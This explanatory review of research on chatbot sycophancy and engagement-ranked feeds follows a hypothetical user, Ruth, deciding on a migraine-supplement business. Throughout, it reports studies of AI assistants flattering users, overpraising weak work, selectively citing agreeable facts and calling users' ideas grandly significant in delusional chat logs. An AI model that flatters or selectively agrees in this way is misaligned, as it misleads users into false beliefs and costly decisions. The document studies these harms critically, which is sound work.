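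With ten facts to choose from instead of two, the chance that at least one supports the false answer rises to 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or more than 99%. An assistant that searches the web for Ruth can choose from far more than ten accounts of supplements, so a ban on false statements might protect her less than it protects the simulated user.

Another remedy is to warn the user. In further simulations, the user knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic but not how often, so she tried to infer this from its replies along with the answer to her question. Far fewer users spiraled. The rate of spiraling was still higher than with an impartial chatbot when 10 to 50% of replies were sycophantic, but it fell once the share reached about 60%. By then the pattern was obvious, so the user stopped trusting the chatbot and her confidence stayed near 50%.

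Combining the remedies didn't eliminate the problem either. A warned user was more vulnerable to a sycophantic chatbot that told only the truth than to one that could make things up, probably because selective use of true facts is harder to detect.

A user who has been warned about a sycophantic assistant should still use what it tells her, but give its support less weight and its objections more. Suppose she knows that it always picks the more agreeable of two true facts. It will find a supporting fact 84% of the time if her stated opinion is right and 64% of the time if she is wrong. Support should therefore multiply her odds of being right by only 1.31, raising her confidence from 50% to 57%, where a naive user would go to 60%. The assistant objects only when both facts are against her, so an objection should lower her confidence from 50% to 31%, where a naive user would stop at 40%.

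The danger to a user who reasons this way is small. If she has the right picture of how the assistant might behave, she will be wrong about 1% of the times she becomes 99% sure of something. So, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible, at most about one user in a hundred can ever reach 99% confidence in the false answer. The large numbers in the table above come from users who don't know that the chatbot is selecting its replies. Chandra and colleagues rightly point out that even a very small increase in risk matters when hundreds of millions of people use these products, but a small increase is a much weaker result than the paper's title might suggest.

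It is less clear how well real people correct for sycophancy. The accountant Eugene Torres, who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who thought he had made a mathematical discovery, both eventually suspected their chatbots of sycophancy but kept spiraling. Conlon and Schwardmann, however, found signs that ordinary users partly allow for it. In their theoretical model, users who correctly expect a slant can recover the information in the advice, so a familiar amount of sycophancy doesn't push their views apart. In their experiment, the chatbot tended to bring the views of opposite-leaning people closer together, more so among those who used AI at least weekly. This fits the idea that people learn to discount agreement, although frequent users may differ in other ways.

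### Tipping points

In the simulations, risk rises steadily with sycophancy. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, get a threshold instead. They describe belief by its log-odds, H, which is zero at 50% confidence, positive when the person leans toward a delusion and negative when she leans toward reality. In the simplest case, where the person has no natural inclination either way, her belief changes at this rate:

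rate of change of H = a × H − 2r × sinh(H)

The first term is the push from the assistant, which is proportional to how far the person already leans. Its strength, a, is the product of the assistant's tendency to echo her and her taste for flattery. The second term is her tendency to drift back toward doubt, and r measures how readily she changes her mind. sinh(H) is almost equal to H when H is small but grows much faster when H is large.

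If a is less than 2r, any leaning fades back into doubt. If a is greater than 2r, even the slightest leaning grows until the person settles into a stable belief on one side. Which side is a matter of chance, so two people who start with nearly the same doubts can end up with opposite convictions.

In the equation, a person's confidence settles at about 68% when a is 10% above the threshold, and at about 90% when a is twice the threshold. Someone slightly over the threshold would be somewhat too sure, but far from delusional.

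The result depends on strong assumptions. The assistant's push has to grow linearly with the user's leaning, and the researchers chose the values of a and r for illustration instead of estimating them from people. The person also drifts back to 50% when left alone, regardless of what she has learned. The user that Chandra and colleagues simulated never forgets, which is partly why even a little sycophancy adds to her risk.

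Their model has its own tipping point, though, for users who are already convinced of the false answer. Such a user states that answer almost every time, so sycophantic replies support it, while 60% of the impartial replies contradict it. If more than about 17% of replies are sycophantic, the replies as a whole favor the false answer, and the conversation is more likely to entrench the user's mistake than to correct it. The tipping point rises to about 42% if the chatbot can only choose between two true facts. A ban on false statements therefore gives convinced users a much better chance of recovery, provided that the chatbot isn't too sycophantic.

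Ghosh and colleagues also consider an assistant that cites sources. Strong evidence from reliable sources can pull a person out of a false belief, even above the threshold. But if the assistant chooses sources that support the view she already leans toward, the citations push her further toward it, as flattery does. In that case, the more she trusts cited sources, the less flattery it takes to trap her.

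### What other sources change

In most of these models the user hears only from the chatbot, but real users also have doctors, friends, books and their own experience. If the sources are independent, they are easy to combine with Bayes's rule, because each one adds its own amount to the log-odds. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) uses this method to combine a person's own impression, an AI's prediction and the judgments of earlier users.

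Suppose a user in the model of Chandra and colleagues is firmly convinced of a false answer, and her chatbot is sycophantic in half of its replies. About 70% of the replies she gets support her mistake. If 60% of the facts she meets elsewhere point to the truth, and she gives each fact the same weight as a reply, she needs more than two outside facts for every chatbot reply before her confidence starts to fall. If all the replies are sycophantic, she needs more than five.

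Stronger evidence can correct a belief faster. Suppose a careful trial of Ruth's supplement found no benefit, and that this result was 20 times more likely if the supplement doesn't work than if it does. That result would outweigh seven agreeable replies. An occasional conversation with a doctor who knows of such a trial could help her more than weak evidence every day.

Other people help only if they know something the user doesn't. In a follow-up, *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026), Ghosh and colleagues simulate a social network in which each user hears from an assistant and from neighbors. Without well-informed members, the network stayed stuck in a false belief. When the researchers turned a few of the best-connected members into "teachers", who steadily moved toward the truth and ignored their neighbors' beliefs, the average belief eventually followed. The researchers assume that these teachers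 learn the truth and stick to it. On a real platform, the best-connected accounts may be popular for reasons other than knowing the truth.

For many people, a social media feed is one of these other sources. It can show Ruth posts by strangers who have never used her assistant, including people whose migraines came back. But a ranked feed selects posts based partly on what she has lingered on before. Batista and Griffiths make a similar point about search engines, where a person who looks up the health risks of caffeine gets different pages from one who looks up its benefits, and doesn't notice that the query was one-sided.

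If a feed chose posts only because they agreed with Ruth, the calculation for the truthful but selective chatbot would also apply to the feed. With ten true posts to choose from, it could nearly always find one that supported her, and she might count that post as an independent check on the assistant. But engagement ranking doesn't select directly for agreement. People also reply to posts that annoy them, so the feed could show Ruth an objection to her theory because it was likely to start an argument.

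## Encouragement for business plans, inventions and personal theories

Ruth can be wrong about gun control for years without losing any money. If she is wrong about the market for migraine supplements, she can lose her savings. Suppose she would have to spend $20,000 on a first batch. If the business succeeded she would make a profit of $30,000, and if it failed she would lose the $20,000:

expected gain = (chance of success × $30,000) − (chance of failure × $20,000)

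The plan is worth trying only if its chance of success is above 40%. If the evidence supports a 20% chance, Ruth would lose $10,000 on average. In the political experiments described earlier, a validating chatbot raised people's certainty by about 4 points. An increase of that size wouldn't change Ruth's decision if she were 20% sure of success, but it could lead her to place the order if she were 38% sure.

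She might also order stock in March and not know until winter whether customers were coming back. Until then, her feedback comes from whomever she chooses to ask, and an assistant or a stranger online loses nothing if she fails. Even good sales wouldn't show that the supplement helps migraines, because an ineffective one can still sell well. Building an invention tests whether it works, but a theory of physics that someone develops at home may never be tested unless a physicist agrees to read it.

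### Praise and what the work deserves

Most tests of sycophancy check whether an assistant agrees with the user. But an assistant can disagree with a plan and still call its author brilliant, so Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, measured praise separately. In simplified form, their score is:

excess praise = praise given − praise warranted

A reply that gives less praise than warranted scores zero. To measure the praise given, a language model picks out each sentence that praises the user, the user's effort or the result, and rates its intensity. The praise warranted depends on how good the contribution is and what one would expect from that person. "Great work" is fair for a five-year-old who has done a simple sum, but excessive for an engineer who has done the same sum.

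The researchers fitted the formula to their own judgments of replies, then tested it on replies they had held back. Given one reply they had judged excessive and one that they hadn't, the formula ranked the pair correctly about 92% of the time. The figure was 84% when they used the judgments of two experienced schoolteachers instead.

They then applied it to four models. In half of the prompts the user only made a statement, and in the other half the user added "What do you think?"

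| Model | Excessive praise, all replies | Statement alone | With "What do you think?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 7.1% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 10.0% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 29.0% | 20.4% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.3% | 29.1% | 35.6% |

At least one of the GPT-5.4 figures is probably wrong, because the model's overall rate should be near 11% if the other two are right. When the researchers read a sample themselves, they also found a slightly higher rate for Claude than for GPT-5.4 (18.6% against 17.0%), so it is unclear which of the two overpraises more. Qwen and DeepSeek overpraised about twice as often as either. Asking for an opinion, as Ruth does, raised the rate for every model.

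The subject made an even bigger difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised in 0.3% of replies about chemistry and 1.3% about economics, but in 41.9% of replies to moral reasoning. For moral reasoning, GPT-5.4 overpraised in 53.9% of replies and DeepSeek in 67.7%. The researchers didn't test business plans, which probably fall somewhere in between because they combine questions that have a right answer, such as Ruth's shipping costs, with matters of judgment, such as whether her story would make a strong brand.

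The models were especially likely to overpraise insight, meaning originality, nuance or depth. They did so in 17 to 43% of replies, depending on the model, compared with 4 to 5% for praise of a completed task. When a user offered the meaningless sentence "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance", Claude praised its poetic quality.

Praise also varied much less than the quality of the work. From the least deserving tenth of contributions to the most deserving, the praise warranted rose from 0.04 to 8.12 on the researchers' scale, but GPT-5.4's praise rose only from 0.43 to 1.87. By this measure, the model overpraised weak contributions and underpraised the best ones. Ruth would therefore learn little from hearing her plan praised, because a worse plan would have received much of the same praise. Vennemeyer and colleagues didn't measure whether users notice this or how excessive praise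 affects them.

### Claims of grand significance

Chatbots praise some users' ideas as much more than insightful. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 391,562 messages between chatbots and 19 users, mostly from conversations with GPT-4o. After reading the logs, the researchers defined 28 codes, or labels, for things a user or chatbot might do, such as dismissing contrary evidence. A Gemini model then applied the codes to every message. In a check of 560 messages, it agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time.

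The chatbots ascribed grand significance to users or their ideas in 37.5% of their messages. One chatbot told a user that an idea was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP" (intellectual property). In 3.6% of messages, the chatbots claimed that other people admired the user. Nine of the 19 logs contained new pseudoscientific theories, on subjects such as faster-than-light travel. One user went from supposed discoveries in mathematics and physics to trying to found a church.

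These rates don't apply to ordinary users. Moore and colleagues selected people who reported that chatbots had harmed them, many of them from a support group, and left out logs that showed no signs of delusion. They had no comparison group of unharmed users, so they couldn't tell whether claims of grand significance are more common in harmful conversations. Conversations tended to continue longer after such a claim. The claims may have kept people talking, or users who were already excited may have both prompted the claims and had more to say.

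### Founders who ask an AI

People who start businesses are a much larger group, and few of them are delusional. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (Lu, Zhao and Zheng, 2026), a review of 112 studies, cites a survey in which 47% of those who founded a business in 2024 had used generative AI, more than double the share a year earlier. AI may also be leading more people to start businesses. *Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) found that startup formation was 20% higher in industries more exposed to generative AI than in less exposed ones.

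Lu and colleagues warn of a loop in which founders' beliefs shape their questions and the answers reinforce those beliefs. A founder who asks why her sleep app for students will succeed is likely to get a list of reasons, though she doesn't yet know whether it will.

The review takes this loop from *Artificial intelligence and new venture creation* (D'Angelo, Cavallo and colleagues, 2026), a case study of a startup with two founders. They were developing a platform to help job seekers present themselves, and they tested their ideas on imaginary customers played by an AI. One founder saw a risk of steering these conversations toward "pre-existing beliefs, which are not very easy to spot". A consultant to the company said this had happened. In response, the founders created an AI interviewer that questioned the imaginary customers using a standard protocol.

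This evidence consists mainly of interviews with six people about one company. D'Angelo and colleagues didn't compare the imaginary customers' answers with those of real customers, or test whether the AI interviewer made the answers more accurate. The loop is plausible, but they didn't measure its effect on the founders' confidence. The review's evidence that sycophancy makes people surer of themselves comes from experiments by Cheng and colleagues, which concerned personal conflicts.

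Some evidence points the other way. The review describes research by Csaszar and colleagues in which AI ratings of business plans correlated with those of experienced investors, so an assistant that overpraises Ruth's plan may still be able to recognize its weaknesses. It also reports that people who use AI tend to be more confident that they can launch a business. Encouragement could reduce distortion for someone who has a good plan but too little confidence.

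*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2026), by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, reports a randomized trial of 640 small business owners in Kenya, recruited in 2023. The researchers gave 322 of them a GPT-4 adviser that answered questions over WhatsApp, then compared their revenue and profit with those of the other owners over the following months.

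The adviser had no detectable effect on average. But owners whose businesses had been performing below the median did nearly 10% worse with it, and those above the median may have done more than 15% better. The evidence is stronger for the loss than for the gain. After a correction for testing several hypotheses, the p-value (the chance of a difference at least this large if the adviser made none) was 0.02 for the loss and 0.09 for the gain.

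The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. Weaker businesses were more likely to adopt generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising more, even where these didn't suit them. Stronger ones more often made changes specific to their own situation. In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (2026), the same researchers conclude that the weaker owners lacked the judgment to filter out bad advice. That explanation fits the data, but it comes from exploratory analyses, not the randomized comparison.

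The trial didn't test sycophancy. Owners typically asked how to find customers or get debtors to pay, and such questions give an assistant less opportunity to flatter than a request for an opinion on a plan. Otis and colleagues also didn't report how confident the advice made people. But they found that access to an AI adviser can cost people money within months, and that the losses fell on the owners who were already doing worse. Ruth has never run a business, so she may have similar trouble telling good advice from bad.

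### Investors who follow people like themselves

Investors on StockTwits, a social network for discussing stocks, tend to seek agreement rather than objections, even though they have money at stake. Users can label their posts as bullish, if they expect a price to rise, or bearish, if they expect it to fall. Cookson, Engelberg and Mullins (2023), in *Echo Chambers*, studied about 400,000 users and found that bulls were five times as likely as bears to follow a user who was bullish about the same stock. As a result, over 50 days a bull saw 62 more bullish messages and 24 fewer bearish ones than a bear did.

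This selection was stronger among users with money at stake. According to a 2021 draft of the study, users who announced that they had traded a stock were two to three times as likely to follow people who agreed with them as users who expressed the same view without trading. Professionals also favored people who agreed with them, though less than others did. The tendency nearly doubled around earnings announcements, when everyone was receiving the same new facts.

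Cookson and colleagues also measured the stocks' abnormal returns, the part of a price change that general market movements don't explain. In the five trading days after a user declared a bullish view, the stock's abnormal return was 1.9% lower on average, and after a bearish view it was 1.9% higher, so users tended to be wrong in both directions. The gap was 2.3% for users whose feeds had been entirely one-sided over the previous month. It was about 1 percentage point smaller for users who had seen an even mix, though they were also wrong on average. This is a correlation, and careless investors may be more likely to build one-sided feeds.

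These users built their own echo chambers by choosing whom to follow, so the differences in exposure are not evidence of a filter bubble. Ruth could do the same by following a dozen people who sell supplements.

She would then hear mostly from people who succeeded. Suppose 10% of supplement businesses succeed, and a successful owner is ten times as likely as a failed one to post about the result. Successes would make up about 53% of the posts, even in a chronological feed that left nothing out. If Ruth took the posts as a fair sample, she would put her chances above the 40% she needs to go ahead.

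There is little direct evidence of how such posts affect would-be founders or traders. Cookson and colleagues cite research by Barber and colleagues, who found that the stocks attracting the most attention on the trading app Robinhood later had negative abnormal returns. This suggests that popularity is a poor guide to what to buy, but the research didn't test the effect of seeing other people's successes.

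No published study appears to have examined assistants and feeds together among people planning a venture. The closest studies in Lu and colleagues' review are about product launches. Cheng and Gao analyzed 291,314 launches on Product Hunt, a website that ranks new products, and found that the share of distinctive ideas fell from 25% to 16% after ChatGPT came out. Kim and colleagues found that solo-founder ventures became more common, but not among the highest-ranked products, and that a growing share of solo launches went a year without an update.

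Neither result shows what the founders believed. The abandoned launches could come from people whom an assistant had encouraged too much, or from people who used AI to test an idea cheaply and dropped it when nobody wanted it. The second would have been a good outcome for Ruth.

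## How a ranked feed responds to a user, and what experiments find

Ruth's assistant responds to what she tells it, while her feed responds mostly to what she does, such as liking a post, replying to it or stopping to read it. When researchers changed the ranking on Facebook and Instagram, or altered recommendations on a copy of YouTube, people's political opinions mostly didn't change. On X, switching the ranking on changed opinions slightly.

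### How X ranks posts

X's "For You" feed is unusually well documented because the company publishes much of its code. It first released the code for its current system in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). In the documentation, X (2026) describes roughly these steps:

1. The system collects recent posts from accounts the user follows. It also searches the rest of X for posts that resemble what she has engaged with before.
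2. It drops duplicates, old posts, posts she has already seen and posts from accounts she has blocked or muted.
3. A model adapted from Grok, a language model made by the company xAI, estimates the chance that she will take each of 15 actions. These include liking the post, replying, dwelling on it, following its author, blocking the author and reporting the post.
4. The system multiplies each chance by a weight and adds up the results.
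5. It lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author, adjusts the scores of posts from accounts she doesn't follow, and shows her the posts that score highest.
6. Her responses join her history, which the model uses for its next predictions.

The fourth step is a weighted sum:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

X's model learns from users' histories which posts to show to whom, so it can show posts about supplements to people with migraines without anyone at X deciding that it should. Separate programs check for spam and posts that break the company's rules.

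In August 2026 X also published the weights. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying a post's link to share it. The negative weights are larger in magnitude: −31.2 for blocking the author, −43.2 for pressing "Not interested" and −234 for reporting the post.

The weights multiply the predicted chances that a single viewer will like or report a post, not the number of people who have done so. Some people therefore wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. On average, the predicted chance of a report is less than a thousandth of the chance of a like, so reports need a large weight to affect the score.

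X keeps adjusting these numbers. A user named Mick read the code in December and put a like at 0.708 and "Not interested" at −55.72 (*X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*). A study of X's feed in one month may therefore not describe the feed a year later.

### Engagement is not agreement

Suppose Ruth's feed has three posts to choose from. In the first, a stranger says that the same mineral ended her headaches. In the second, a pharmacist mentions that migraines often stop for a while on their own. The third calls people who sell migraine supplements frauds who prey on the sick. With invented weights of 1 for a like, 5 for a reply and −20 for a block, they might score like this:

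| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of a block | Score | Score if a reply had a weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with Ruth | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Challenges her mildly | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.004 | 0.11 | −0.01 |
| Provokes outrage | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.006 | 0.33 | 0.01 |

The outrage post scores 0.05 × 1 + 0.08 × 5 − 0.006 × 20 = 0.33. Ruth is half as likely to like it as she is to like the agreeing post, and six times as likely to block its author. It still ranks first because she is four times as likely to reply to it.

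If a reply had the same weight as a like, the agreeing post would come first, even with the same user and the same posts. Whether Ruth's feed flatters or provokes her therefore depends partly on a weight that an engineer can change. The pharmacist's post, which could teach her the most, comes last with either weight.

X's August weights for these three actions rank the posts in the same order as the invented weights, with scores of about 0.12, 0.05 and 0.24. But if Ruth's chance of pressing "Not interested" were 0.6 percentage points higher for the outrage post than for the others, that post would drop to last. Very small differences in the model's predictions can therefore change the order.

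Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found a similar pattern in real feeds. They recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024 and used a browser extension to collect each person's For You feed and the feed of accounts they followed. Participants answered a survey about 19 values, ranging from humility to hedonism (Stanford University, *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, 2026). Posts from accounts they followed tended to reflect their values, but the posts that the ranking amplified tended to conflict with them.

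Replies seem to explain much of this conflict. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that the mismatch between people's values and the posts they engaged with appeared mainly in the posts they replied to. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but they appeared to influence the ranking more than actions people took more often. The effect was stronger among Democrats, and Epstein said more research was needed to find out why. The study was observational, so it couldn't show what would happen if X gave replies less weight.

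X may have fixed part of the problem since. Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, responded that angry replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait" in the feed. He said that in July 2026 X multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for posts by friends, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's engagement ranking showed users more emotionally charged posts hostile to the other political side than a newest-first feed did. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) compared X's two feeds and found that the ranked one amplified toxic content by 39% and polarizing content by 32%.

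These averages combine very different results for left- and right-leaning users. Toxic content rose by 80% for left-leaning users but did not change significantly for right-leaning users. The ranking also showed left-leaning users over 22% more right-leaning content, and right-leaning users 17% less left-leaning content. This looks like a filter bubble for right-leaning users, but nearly the opposite for left-leaning users. The researchers interpreted it as a general tilt toward right-leaning posts, not as a sign that the feed matches each user's politics.

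The accounts a person follows may shape their feed more than ranking does. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025), an audit from the 2022 US midterm elections, found that Twitter's ranking affected how partisan people's feeds were and how much low-quality information they contained. But these effects were small compared with the differences between users whose networks had different political leanings.

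### Experiments on Facebook, Instagram and YouTube

A feed can change what people see without changing what they think. During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta on large experiments that altered real users' Facebook and Instagram feeds.

One experiment replaced the ranked feed with a newest-first feed on both platforms. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that this substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their engagement, but had no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes. A second experiment removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. This reduced the amount of political news they saw, but again had no detectable effect on their beliefs or opinions.

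The third was the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, described earlier, in which showing people a third fewer posts from like-minded sources didn't measurably change their attitudes. This may be partly because the change exposed them to only slightly more disagreement, since the replacement posts came mostly from sources that leaned neither way. Participants also engaged with the remaining like-minded posts at a higher rate, which partly offset the cut.

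Politics also made up only 6.9% of the typical user's feed, and just over half of that came from like-minded sources. If political posts from those sources fell by a third, as their other posts did, the experiment removed about one like-minded political post from every 80 posts in a typical feed. Nyhan and colleagues cut all kinds of posts from like-minded sources partly because posts about other subjects can carry political cues too. Even so, the result may be better evidence of how little politics a typical Facebook feed contained than of what a heavily political feed can do.

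Another fear is that YouTube's recommendations lead viewers step by step toward extreme videos. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a site that resembled YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In three of them, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more, each from a set of four recommendations.

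For some participants, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, and for the others, two did. People with clear views started with a video from their own side, and moderates started with one from a randomly chosen side.

The slanted recommendations raised the share of videos people watched from their own side by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 points among conservatives. Their opinions mostly stayed the same, although the experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on a policy scale from 0 to 1. The exceptions came from one experiment on the minimum wage, in which slanted recommendations moved conservatives to the right by 0.03 and moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05.

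In the fourth experiment, the researchers chose the whole sequence of videos, which stayed at one level of extremity or became more extreme. This didn't have a detectable polarizing effect either.

The sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, so the experiments did not measure the effect of months of viewing. But opinions can change in that time, since moderates were affected by which side the first video took. Those estimated effects were two or three times as large as the smallest effect of recommendations that the experiments could reliably detect. The recommendations may have had little effect because they changed so little of what people watched. A difference of 6 to 12 percentage points over four choices is about a quarter to a half of one video.

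Real YouTube recommendations seem to be less slanted than those in these experiments. Liu and colleagues found that extreme videos on YouTube led to slightly more moderate recommendations. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2024) compared automated accounts that copied real people's viewing with accounts that followed the recommendations by fixed rules. Relying on the recommendations alone led to less partisan viewing, especially for heavy partisans. When partisan accounts switched to moderate videos, the sidebar stopped reflecting their earlier preference within about 30 videos. These findings apply to YouTube after its 2019 algorithm change, and earlier versions may have been worse.

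### The experiment on X

Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment without X's cooperation. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed and a newest-first one. The researchers recruited US users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Nearly 5,000 people finished the study.

About three quarters of the participants had been using the ranked feed beforehand, and the rest had been using the newest-first feed. The study therefore contained two experiments, one that switched ranking on for people who had not been using it and one that switched it off for people who had.

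| Outcome | Effect of switching ranking on (1,206 people) | Effect of switching ranking off (3,759 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that the investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |

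These effects are in standard deviations. Switching ranking on had a statistically significant effect on every outcome in the table except partisanship and affective polarization, while switching it off had no statistically significant effect on any of them.

Opinions shifted by about 2 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 20. In a simpler comparison, 25% of those who switched to the ranked feed found the investigations unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the newest-first feed.

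The shift matches what the ranked feed contained. Conservative posts appeared in it 20% more often than in the newest-first feed, posts by political activists 27% more often, and posts by news organizations 58% less often. Conservative posts also made up a larger share of the political content that Democrats saw, but Democrats' opinions hardly changed. Most of the effect seems to have come from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably. If so, the feed mainly changed the opinions of people who were already fairly open to conservative views.

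Gauthier and colleagues attribute the lack of a reversal to the accounts people followed. Those who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. As a result, even their newest-first feeds would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. People who turned ranking off kept following the accounts they had before, so they continued to see posts from many of them.

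A ranked feed can influence whom people follow, which makes it harder to tell a filter bubble from an echo chamber that people build for themselves. Suppose the ranking shows Ruth a post by someone who sells supplements, and she follows the seller. She would then see the seller's posts even in a newest-first feed. A researcher who looked at her account a year later would see only that she had chosen to follow the seller, and might conclude that ranking had not influenced what she saw.

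The experiment shows that ranking can move opinions, in this case to the right. It does not show that ranking makes them less accurate, because a move to the right is not in itself distortion and the survey asked largely about priorities and judgments.

### Why the results differ

The results conflict less than they seem to. Neither switching X's ranking on or off nor the changes on Facebook altered affective polarization. The shifts on X were in opinions about current events, which are probably less fixed than party loyalty. However, other researchers did change affective polarization by moving hostile political posts up or down in X's feed.

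The choice of survey questions can't fully explain the difference in results, because Gauthier and colleagues asked all their participants the same ones. People who switched ranking off used the same platform over the same period, and their opinions didn't change. The estimated effect across all political attitudes combined was 0.02 standard deviations to the right, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. A full reversal of the effect of switching ranking on would have been about −0.12. A study of X that only switched ranking off, as the newest-first experiment did on Facebook and Instagram, would therefore also have found no effect.

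The two groups on X differed in background as well as in what they had seen before. People who had chosen the newest-first feed were slightly older, more often college-educated and more likely to use X for news. When the researchers reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics, the results barely changed. But the researchers couldn't adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, which might affect both a person's choice of feed and their response to a new one.

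Prior exposure still seems the best explanation, because the researchers observed a mechanism for it. But the evidence for that mechanism is more limited than the evidence on opinions, because only 556 of the people who had started with the newest-first feed shared data on the accounts they followed.

Experiments in which people stopped using Facebook fit the same explanation. Unlike a change in ranking, leaving the platform also removes posts from followed accounts. One experiment in 2018 reduced political polarization. Another, during the 2020 election, appeared to reduce support for Trump, but the result did not meet the significance threshold set in advance.

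The length of the experiments explains little of the difference between the results on X and Facebook, since the Facebook experiment with like-minded sources lasted longer than the one on X. Length could matter more for the YouTube results, where people watched for less than half an hour.

Political posts were also more common on X, making up about half of what participants saw in its ranked feed, compared with 7% for the typical Facebook user in 2020. The two studies classified posts differently, but the gap is so wide that a change in ranking probably affects far more political content on X. X's ranking also moved users of both parties in the same direction, which shifted the average opinion. If a ranking moved liberals to the left and conservatives to the right, the average might not change, though a measure of polarization should show the shift.

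The Facebook experiments may also have missed effects as small as some of those found on X. Nyhan and colleagues, for example, might not have been able to rule out an effect of 0.08 standard deviations. No experiment has shown that switching ranking on would change opinions on Facebook, and it would now be hard to find many users who have never had a ranked feed there.

Ruth's situation is closer to switching ranking on than to switching it off. Before that month, she had seen few posts about supplements and had no settled opinion of them, which suggests that a feed could influence her more than most of these experiments imply. Liu and colleagues also caution that opinions on less prominent issues may be easier to move. They avoided subjects such as vaccine skepticism for ethical reasons, so their experiments leave out some of the beliefs people worry about most.

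### What simulations add

Researchers can simulate ten years of people's feeds, which would be hard to follow in real life, and feeds they expect to do harm, which they can't ethically give to real people. A modeler gives each simulated person an opinion, then writes one rule for which posts the person sees and another for how those posts change the opinion.

Suppose half the supplement posts in Ruth's feed support her at first. Each day, the ranking multiplies the odds that a post is supportive by the ratio of her engagement with supportive posts to her engagement with critical ones. If she engages 20% more with supportive posts than with critical ones, supportive posts make up 86% of the supplement posts after ten days. If she instead likes to argue with critics and engages 10% less with supportive posts, their share falls to 26%.

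The calculation shows that a slight preference can soon produce a lopsided feed, and that the same ranking rule can lead toward agreement or away from it. Simulations can reveal such possibilities, including ones a short experiment would miss. Liu and colleagues mention earlier work on another loop, in which a recommendation system learns from behavior that its own recommendations have influenced and can make users' behavior more alike as a result.

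These results are weaker evidence than experiments because they follow from rules the modeler chose. Real ranking systems have features the example leaves out, such as X's limits on repeated authors. YouTube's recommendations, as described above, don't steadily become more extreme. Ruth's feed could also become 86% supportive without changing her confidence, unless the modeler adds a rule that supportive posts persuade her. The political experiments on Facebook and YouTube found little sign of such persuasion.

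A simulation can also match a real pattern without identifying its cause. In a bounded-confidence model, simulated people meet in random pairs, and their opinions move closer only if they are already fairly similar. On a 100-point opinion scale, the group ends up agreeing when people accept differences of up to 50 points, but it typically splits into two camps when they accept only 20. This split occurs without any ranking, so if another modeler adds a ranking rule and two camps form, the resemblance to real politics is poor evidence that ranking caused the real division.

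Simulations become more useful as measurements replace guesses. In the simple example, removing the ranking would return Ruth's feed to an even mix of posts. The X experiment suggests a more realistic rule, in which she follows some of the accounts the ranking shows her and keeps following them after the ranking is removed. Part of the slant would then remain.

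## The paths that join assistant and feed

Ruth's assistant and her feed can influence each other through her own behavior, through data that a company shares between its products, through posts that assistants help write or later look up, and through the training of new models. The companies behind assistants and feeds also have similar reasons to keep people using their products. Company documents describe several of these paths in detail, but there is very little evidence about how they affect what people believe.

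| Path | What passes along it | Direction | Evidence that it exists | Evidence of an effect on belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Interests, beliefs and questions | Both ways | Experiments on some of the steps | None for the whole path |
| Data | Chats, and activity on the platform | Both ways | Meta's announcements and policies | None |
| Content | Posts, phrases and arguments | Both ways | Ordinary features of the products | Experiments on the assistant's part |
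| Training | Posts, messages and ratings | From people to new models, and back | Policies on the use of posts | A mathematical model and simulations |
| Incentives | Nothing, but the same motive acts on both | None | Companies' advertising businesses | None |

### Through the user

A person can carry ideas between any assistant and any feed, even if the two belong to rival companies that share no data. When the assistant's praise leads Ruth to read, follow and post more about supplements, the feed's ranking system can learn from this new behavior. The feed can also influence what she asks the assistant next and how she words it. After reading several success stories, she might ask why the supplement works instead of whether it does.

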